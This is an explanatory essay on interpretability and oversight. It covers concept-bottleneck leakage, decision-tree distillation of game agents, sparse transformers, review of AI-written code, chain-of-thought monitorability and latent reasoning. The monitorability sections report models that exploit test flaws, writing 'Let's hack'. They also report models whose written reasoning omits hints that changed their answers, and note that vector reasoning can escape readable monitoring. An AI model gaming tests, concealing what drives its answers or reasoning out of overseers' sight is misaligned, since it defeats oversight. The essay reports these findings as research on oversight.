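A concept unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call *leakage*. Leakage happens most easily with *soft* concepts, which can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas *hard* concepts are either yes or no.

Suppose the delivery robot now has a camera and a unit for red doors. The unit outputs 0.9 for a red door with a lock light on and 0.7 for a red door with the light off. Both values mean "probably red", so the unit passes a test of the concept. But the second part of the network has learned to send the robot through only when the value is below 0.8, so it is using the unit to detect locks. Someone reading 0.7 would assume it reflected slight uncertainty about the colour. If she corrected it to 1 because the door is obviously red, the robot would not enter an unlocked door.

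*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here *y* is the correct answer, *c* is the hard concept, *ĉ* is the soft one, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the red doors are locked, knowing only that a door is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether to enter. The soft value removes all of it, so 1 bit leaks for each red door.

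Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards the network for passing along anything that helps with the final answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage also occurs when the two parts are trained separately. Soft concepts helped with a task even when they were unrelated to it, and adding more random concepts increased the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that soft values preserve some of the structure of the original data, much as distances to a few arbitrary landmarks can fix a ship's position.

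*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that high concept accuracy cannot rule out leakage, because a unit that predicts its assigned concept can also carry other information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure this extra information. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on which classifier they used.

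Using hard concepts or training the parts separately can reduce leakage, but an incomplete list of concepts is a bigger problem when the concepts are hard. If the robot's only concepts are red doors and stairs, it cannot pass on the fact that a floor is wet. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for tolerating some leakage. Designers can also add a *side channel*, a route from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. This can recover the lost accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can then cleanly correct a single concept, because the side channel may carry the same information.

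Newer methods reduce the work of listing and labelling concepts. A language model can propose the list, and a network trained on images and captions can score how well each concept fits each image. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage makes the concepts less meaningful and corrections to them less effective. An easily produced list may therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses.

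Engineers have also built concept layers into language models. Chung-En Sun, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that their models came within about a percentage point of ordinary networks at classifying text. Writing text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need, so their version for writing text also has unnamed units. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, roughly 100,000 more that it found in training, and an unlabelled remainder. The company reported that the concepts supplied over 80 per cent of the contribution to each predicted piece of text, which leaves a sizeable share to the unlabelled remainder.

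### Fitting a decision tree to a trained network

*Distillation into a program* leaves the network unchanged and fits a readable tree or program to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted policies that a computer could check with mathematical proofs, which is much easier for a tree than for a network.

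A small tree can't copy every decision of a large network, so the method has to determine which decisions matter most. VIPER uses two quantities. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the network expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the reward it expects if it follows that policy from the start. VIPER gives each state a weight of

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a).

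Suppose the two available actions in a state are worth 10 and 9.9. The better one gives V(s) = 10, so the weight is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. If the actions in a second state are worth 10 and −5, the weight is 10 − (−5) = 15, and VIPER is 150 times as likely to pick the second state when it draws training examples. A tree that chooses wrongly in 20 states of the first kind loses 20 × 0.1 = 2 points of reward, while a tree that chooses wrongly in one state of the second kind loses 15. A method that only counts mistakes would rank the second tree higher.

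The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Sample these states according to their weights and fit a decision tree to them.
3. Run the tree and label each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a tree's mistakes lead it into situations the network never encounters, and without examples from those situations the tree would not learn how to recover.

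The weight is only an approximation when there are more than two actions. If the actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −5, the state gets a weight of 15 even if the tree is likely to confuse only the first two.

For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (its tests and final actions) that achieved the maximum score of 21. DAGGER, an older method that ignores the values of the actions, needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. The trees received a short list of measurements, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of the picture.

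Bastani and colleagues also distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The tree achieved a perfect score in 50 test games, but a program that searched for starting positions from which it could lose found one. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, then used the program to prove that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

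In this case people found, understood and corrected a fault, then proved that the correction worked. The proof covers only the simplified game, whose rules of motion they knew exactly, and assumes a minimum ball speed. They could not do the same for Atari Pong because they had no exact description of how it works. The original network did not lose from the position that exposed the fault in the tree, but they could not tell whether the network had faults of its own.

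### Trees against networks

A computer can check a tree that is much too large for a person to follow. To control a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that anyone can trace the path through a deep tree to a single action, but nobody can work through the whole policy in their head. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

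*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) combined concept layers with distillation in agents called SCoBots, which later lost the least performance on altered Atari games. A SCoBot starts with a list of objects and uses fixed formulas to compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER then turns that network into a decision tree. In guided versions, people removed concepts they considered unimportant and sometimes added rewards.

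| Game | SCoBot, no guidance | SCoBot, guided | Network using images | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

SCoBots kept up with the networks in this test, but they had the advantage of a nearly perfect list of objects from the console's memory, while the networks had to learn from images. The networks also scored far below their best. The same kind of network scored 13,297 on an older version of Kangaroo, which lacked the newer version's randomly repeated actions.

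The relations mattered much more to the trees than to networks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them, the trees got worse on six of the nine games they tested, while a network using the same objects got noticeably worse on only one. A tree that tests one number at a time cannot easily work out a distance from two positions, as a network can, so the readable version depended more on its designers to supply such relations.

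Hybrid designs like this have become common. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies published between 2017 and mid-2025 that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. About 45 per cent built hybrid systems and 29 per cent extracted symbols from trained networks. Few of the studies tested their results on people.

### The Pong agent that ignored the ball

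Delfosse and colleagues read a SCoBot's decision tree for Pong and found that it largely ignored the ball. To return the ball, the agent should move its paddle to where the ball is going, but the tree mostly tested the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's.

The shortcut worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle a more reliable cue.

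To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The SCoBot's score fell to about the level of random play. So did the score of an ordinary deep network, which had evidently learned a similar shortcut. A common method of explaining networks, which maps the parts of the image that matter, had not revealed this shortcut. The map highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but it did not show how the network used them.

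Removing the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects corrected its behaviour. Agents trained with the shorter list could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent, and they scored no lower on the original (17.5 against 17.2).

Readability mainly helped here in finding the fault. Someone who already knew about it could also train an ordinary network on images with the opponent painted out. The discovery depended on the tree having a separate, named input for the opponent. This fault could not have been visible in Bastani and colleagues' Pong trees, because their inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle.

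Named concepts also made it easier to change an agent's goal, though the changes could have unintended results. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for staying close to the two flags that mark a gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the guided agent's score came much closer to a human's.

### Language models with most of their weights removed

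In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network easier to read without giving it a list of concepts. (A *transformer* is the type of network behind most language models.) They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace.

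They then gave each model 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close some text. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of units and connections, that could perform it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. They used the number of connections in these circuits as a measure of readability. At the same task performance, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

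The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The average determines whether the model writes one closing bracket or two. Suppose the model writes two if the average is above 0.1. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, so it correctly writes two. If the same two brackets are spread over 40 pieces, the average drops to 0.05 and it writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and tests confirmed it. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability.

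This is good evidence of the kind of understanding an overseer needs, because the researchers predicted how the system would fail in a case they had not tried. But a researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which the team had chosen because they looked simple.

Gao and colleagues also measured the trade-off that DARPA had only sketched. They plotted each model's prediction error against the average size of its circuits. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. So the trade-off exists at any given size, but a developer can reduce it by training a larger model.

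Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect this method to produce a frontier model. They also acknowledge that small circuits are not always understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the basic approach and reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

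### Waymo's readable outputs

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines learned and readable representations in a commercial system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), parts of its main driving model pass one another *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The model also outputs things people can name, including objects, their attributes and a map of the road. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, this component can signal that Waymo's car should turn around or take another route.

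Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate the large model and installs them in its cars. A separate part of the onboard system checks each path the network generates. The named outputs support these checks, simulation and training.

The embeddings are a side channel in Koh and colleagues' sense. An engineer can see from the list of objects whether the car detected a cyclist, but the driving decision may also depend on information that is not in the list. Similarly, a check that compares the path with the listed objects cannot account for a cyclist the system failed to detect.

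Waymo argues that this design is necessary in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure *end-to-end* systems, single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Axios notes that strict safety standards would also favour Waymo, which has had many more years to collect data and run tests.

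Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the contrast between Waymo's supposed handwritten rules and Tesla's learning is greatly exaggerated. It cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that learns to generate driving paths, detect objects and map roads directly from camera images.

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That figure reflects the sensors, maps, training and checks together. The 2025 post does not compare cars with and without the named outputs, so readers cannot tell how much of the safety comes from them.

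## Whether people can check what they can read, 1976 to 2026

Concept units, decision trees and Waymo's lists of objects all give an overseer named parts to read. This helps only if the names are accurate and the overseer can predict what the parts will do together. Critics have questioned the accuracy of such names since the 1970s. In the 1990s, researchers began testing whether people can make these predictions, and the results have mostly been discouraging.

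### A routine called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott accused his fellow AI researchers of fooling themselves with names. His example was a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, then treats the name as a reason to think that the program understands. Such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. The note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes this passage from Melanie Mitchell, who counts such names among the persistent fallacies of AI.

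The same test works on rules. Here are three for the delivery robot, with and without their names:

| With names | Renamed |
|---|---|
| If the floor is wet and the parcel is heavy, the route is unsafe. | If G0012 and G0013, then G0014. |
| If the route has stairs, the route is unsafe. | If G0015, then G0014. |
| If the route is unsafe and nobody has given permission, stop. | If G0014 and not G0016, then G0017. |

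Someone who sees only the right-hand column can still work out a lot about how the rules behave. No rule concludes G0012, G0013, G0015 or G0016, so those four facts must come from sensors or people. G0016 always prevents G0017. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four facts, five lead to G0017. Deleting the middle rule would leave G0015 with no effect and change nothing else.

But the reader can't tell whether G0017 means "stop" or "speed up". The rules might not even be about a robot. A lender could use the same three to refuse a loan to anyone who has both a new job and large debts, or who has been bankrupt, unless they have a guarantor.

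The names fill this gap, but the rules don't ensure that the names are correct. For example, the robot's camera labelled the red fire cabinet RED-DOOR.

### Are networks any worse?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took this argument further in a LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The calculations don't use these labels. The same code could model how exercise and room temperature affect sleep if the labels were changed, and the diagram looks much less interpretable when the labels are random strings.

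Wentworth thinks interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. On that view, checking that a node labelled "tree" represents trees is no easier than checking what a unit in a network represents. He even sees an advantage in networks, since people aren't tempted to think they know what an unlabelled unit means.

Several commenters accepted much of this but thought the title went too far. One pointed out that a model with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, although a trillion may be as hard to interpret as a quadrillion. Another argued that explicit structure leaves less to inspect. If researchers discovered that a network was carrying out a known kind of probabilistic reasoning over an enormous diagram, they would count that as great progress even if they couldn't read the diagram. People who build such a diagram directly have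 that knowledge from the start.

Wentworth seems right about labels, but he understates how useful the structure is. To check that "stairs" in a rule or a stairs unit in a network means stairs, someone has to show the system many routes and see what activates the rule or unit. Leakage raises the same doubt about what concept units mean. But even with the rules renamed, a reader could trace each conclusion and predict the effect of an edit, and a computer could prove that G0015 without G0016 always leads to G0017. Bastani and colleagues used this kind of structure to repair their Pong tree and prove that it never loses.

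Such a proof applies only to the symbols. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns of a gap between a proof and the software it is supposed to cover. There is also a gap between the software and the building, because the robot's detector may miss a staircase.

### Judging whether rules are safe

Even if the names are accurate, the overseer still has to reason correctly about the rules, and Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, doubted that people could. They examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described systems written in temporal logic as interpretable or transparent, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

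There was already some evidence from other formal languages. Siu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s with computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a formal statement mentioned real things, they tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. This is close to McDermott's complaint, except that here the names misled people even though they were accurate. In another study, students on a specification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time, but its logical implications only 79 per cent and its incomplete operations 63 per cent.

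Siu and colleagues' own experiment used signal temporal logic, or STL, which expresses what must be true throughout a period or at some moment within it. They showed 62 people a simple game on a grid, in which a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without going near any stationary red agents. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules for the blue agent, and had to choose one of three answers:

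- every plan that follows the rules wins;
- no plan can follow the rules;
- some plan follows the rules and loses.

An invented example shows why readable rules can be hard to check. Suppose the rules require an agent to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, and at home at some point in the same 20 steps. An agent that starts at home meets the second requirement before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there, instead of following the obvious plan of fetching the flag and returning. Both rules are easy to read, but neither requires the agent to come home *after* it reaches the flag.

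Participants answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. In half of the cases, every plan won, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, so they were usually right when the rules were sound and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Missing a possible loss is the mistake an overseer most needs to avoid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

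Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the rules were shown as formulas, English text or a decision tree, so unfamiliar notation doesn't explain the result. People preferred the English, though. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were very confident in their answers whether they were right or wrong.

The follow-up *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested 55 participants in three groups. Two of the groups had to draw routes before answering. To approve a set of rules, they had to draw three routes that followed the rules and won, and to reject it, one that followed the rules and lost. For one of these two groups, software also checked that each route followed the rules. The third group only had to answer. This time participants had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

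| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. One reason may be that three winning routes are weak evidence that no losing route exists. People who wrongly approved unsound rules were more likely to have drawn routes that followed the rules. They had understood what the rules allowed but had not found the exception.

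One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Siu and colleagues suggest that the training of auditors and lawyers, who are used to looking for ways round a rule, might be useful. Software can also search for losing plans, as it did for the Pong tree, if someone can define losing precisely.

Both experiments lasted a single session, and most participants were new to the logic. In the Z experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, so an engineer who has worked with one system for a long time would probably do better. But a real robot's rules are much longer, and its surroundings change.

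### Clear models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a representation simpler than logic, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Participants used it to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw one with eight features. Half of each group could see the numbers inside the model, and half saw only its predictions. In the four experiments, which involved 3,800 people, the predictions were the same or nearly the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

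People who could see inside the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow it, even on ordinary apartments, where following it exactly would have been more accurate than adjusting its predictions themselves.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $700,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of the same size. Participants who could see the numbers corrected this absurd valuation less than those who saw only the prediction, although the numbers should have made the mistake easier to catch. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

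Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then did no worse than the rest. In the fourth, a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual removed nearly all the difference. So the harm is easy to prevent, at least with members of the public pricing apartments.

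The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the model. They saw how much value it assigned to a bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit that. This suggests that a readable model is more useful to someone who studies it for flaws in advance than to someone who glances at it while working through a queue of cases.

### Too large to work through

The clear two-feature model was easy to predict because people could do the sum. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton calls this property *simulatability*, meaning that a person can work through every step from the input and the model's parameters to the output in a reasonable time.

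Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. Lipton questions the common claim that linear models, like the one for apartments, are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree can be harder to work through than a small network. Even eight features were hard to work through in the first two apartment experiments, where people who could see inside the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output.

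If a decision tree splits in two at every test, reaching any one of its 1,024 possible endings takes only ten tests. But if tracing one path takes a minute, tracing all of them takes about 17 hours.

Rules that interact are harder to check. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, and a full-time checker who spent a minute on each pair would need about 160 years. Most of those pairs are unrelated, and a program can find the ones that share a symbol, so nobody has to check all of them by hand. But the checker then relies on the program's sorting and on whatever tests the company runs, and no longer sees the whole system.

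People do manage some very large symbolic systems. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Unity, a video game engine too complex for any one person to understand. Engineers can work on such a system because they built it in parts with known functions, and somebody understands each part. This depends on people having time to read what their colleagues add.

### More code than reviewers

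*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a software company produced code much faster. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output meant the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

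The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
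|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough counts. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were about 310 later. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were carefully reviewing more pull requests. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

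Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although a team can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the problem. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

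The figures may have stayed steady because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the human approvals they replaced had never caught much. The study can't separate these explanations, because automated review reached the whole company at about the same time. It also covers only one company, with generous budgets and many new projects.

Code kept its advantages for oversight throughout. Anyone at the company could still open a file, run it, test it or undo a change, and the automated reviewers relied on the same text. However, about a third of changes in April 2026 had no human reviewer, which weakened the case for treating readable code as a safeguard.

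AI companies face the same problem with the code they use to build new models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code, without working much faster on average.

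Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people responsible for the code instead of the code itself. An independent auditor would pick a piece of finished work and ask them to explain, without help from an AI, how it works, how it fails and why they designed it that way. With the last question, the auditor would be asking for the kind of reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. If nobody could answer adequately, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

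A modest number of random audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits find no failures is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 per cent. If only one project in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits to bring that chance below 1 per cent. The proposal is untested, and passing an audit would show that people can explain their work, but they could still have missed its faults. The experts in Siu and colleagues' study knew the logic well, yet were as confident about the rules they misjudged as about those they judged correctly.

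## Reasoning and memory kept in text, 2022 to 2026

Nobody planned for language models to reason in readable text. A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text that people mostly wrote for one another. Its knowledge is a distributed representation across billions of weights, but its output is words. In 2022 researchers found that models solved harder problems when they wrote out the steps first. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" after each question, and one OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

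These written steps are called *text reasoning*, or chain of thought. They gave overseers a partial record of the work, which earlier networks had lacked. The record was in ordinary language rather than a vocabulary that a designer had drawn up.

### Why it helps to write a step down

A language model produces one token at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and runs the stack again. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token.

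Suppose a small model can do two dependent steps of arithmetic in one pass through its layers, and the problem is ((3 × 4) + 5) × 2 − 6. This takes four steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. In the first pass, the model computes 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 5 = 17. If it has to answer at that point, it can only guess. If it writes "17" instead, that number becomes part of the input to the next pass, which can do the last two steps, 17 × 2 = 34 and 34 − 6 = 28.

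*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's written reasoning as its working memory. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but only a written token can carry it from the top layer back to the bottom. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

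Reasoning in text writes out part of a long computation, but people may still be unable to follow it. In principle, a model could use "17" to mean something other than the number. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words with their ordinary meanings because they learned from human writing, a tendency that further training could weaken. Shorter computations can also bypass the text, because later tokens draw on internal values that the network calculated for earlier ones, much as information can bypass a concept layer through a side channel.

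### When a task needs the text

A model may write out its reasoning because it could not do the task otherwise, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, or merely because it tends to, which they call propensity. If a language model ran the delivery robot, it would not need written steps to stop at a flight of stairs. It might write "There are stairs, so I will stop", but the network could have made that decision without the sentence, perhaps for some other reason. To fit twelve deliveries around four closed corridors and a low battery, the model would probably have to keep intermediate results in the text, so altering one of them should change the plan. Researchers test for this dependence by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

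When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the reasoning it writes can omit what influenced that answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

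An overseer can learn more from alarming text than from innocent text. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in a test often write something like "Let's hack", which is worth catching whether or not the model needed to write it. Innocent text is good evidence that a model is not acting harmfully only if the harmful act would have required written reasoning. Even then, the harmful part of the reasoning may be short enough for the model to do without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, especially those that involve planning ahead, probably require extended reasoning, but they leave the question open.

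For this reason, recent work measures *monitorability* instead of readability. Even flawless English can score badly on this measure. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

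### Agents that keep notes

Text also lets a system adapt without changing its weights. An agent built on a language model can write to a file, and if its later input includes the file's contents, its past experience changes its behaviour.

In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes notes about its failed attempts and uses them when it tries again. In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and its first attempt failed. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it would go there before looking for the mug. With this note in its input, it succeeded on the second attempt. Over repeated attempts at 134 such tasks, the agent with notes completed 130. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

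A person can read that note, see why the agent now goes to desk 1, and delete the note if someone moves the lamp. Deleting the note restores the earlier behaviour, apart from the effects of anything the agent did or wrote in the meantime. By contrast, the update that taught version B of the delivery robot about red doors also sent it down the stairs.

Notes also address an older complaint about symbols. Soar, ACT-R and CLARION could learn in readable form only by rearranging features that a designer had supplied. A language-model agent can write "The floor outside the kitchen is wet after five, so use the other corridor" even if no designer gave it a symbol for wetness, provided it gets information about the floor from a camera or a person. The concept comes from the language it was trained on.

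A note's effect still depends on the network that reads it. The line about the kitchen might also stop the robot from delivering *to* the kitchen. If two notes conflict, the file does not determine which one prevails, whereas XCON was built to favour the more specific rule. An outdated note, like the rule about deadly lava, stays wrong until something tests it.

Agents keep *skills* in files too. In the format that Anthropic introduced in 2025, each skill is a folder containing written instructions for a kind of task, and sometimes programs. The model reads a short description of every skill and opens the full instructions when they are relevant to the task.

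In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues list memory features among the ways that widely used AI systems already adapt after release, while changing the weights after release is still a research topic. A product can therefore keep adapting even if its model's weights never change.

### Feeding back vectors instead of words

Text carries little information compared with a network's internal state. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The top layer, from which the model chooses that token, might hold a *vector* (a list of numbers) with 4,000 entries of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. The network may not use all that capacity, but choosing a single token discards most of the information there.

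*Latent reasoning* keeps the vector. Shibo Hao and colleagues published an influential version in 2024 called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". While reasoning, their model feeds the vector from the top of the stack back in as the next input, then gives its answer in words. In the arithmetic example, it would pass on a vector that represents 17, and possibly other things, without ever writing "17". Hao and colleagues trained the model in stages, starting with written solutions and replacing one written step with vectors, then two, and so on.

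Coconut was tested on GPT-2, a small model even then. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens and vectors the model produced.

| | Written steps | Coconut | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 16.5% (2.2) |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut was much more accurate than written reasoning and produced less than a third as much output. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a vector's ability to keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. On the maths problems, Coconut reduced output by about as much, but its accuracy was nearly nine percentage points lower than that of written reasoning.

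The vectors were partly readable. For a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60, Hao and colleagues translated one vector into its nearest tokens and got 180 and 9, both sensible intermediate results. But the training did not require vectors to be near any token, and a larger model might form many that are not near one.

A related design, *recurrent depth*, runs the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. With two runs, the small model in the arithmetic example could do all four steps and write "28" immediately. The model can still reason in text on longer problems.

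Recurrent depth seems to have reached a leading commercial model in 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* recounts a September report by The Information that OpenAI had used the technique in developing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny it. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety document for the model, describes Astra's recurrent depth as small. Astra still writes out reasoning that people can read, unlike a model that uses no words until it answers.

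### Memories that are not sentences

The same choice arises for memory. Many agents already use vectors to index and search their notes, but the model still reads the notes as text. In a *vector memory*, the model reads the vectors themselves, and there may be no text version.

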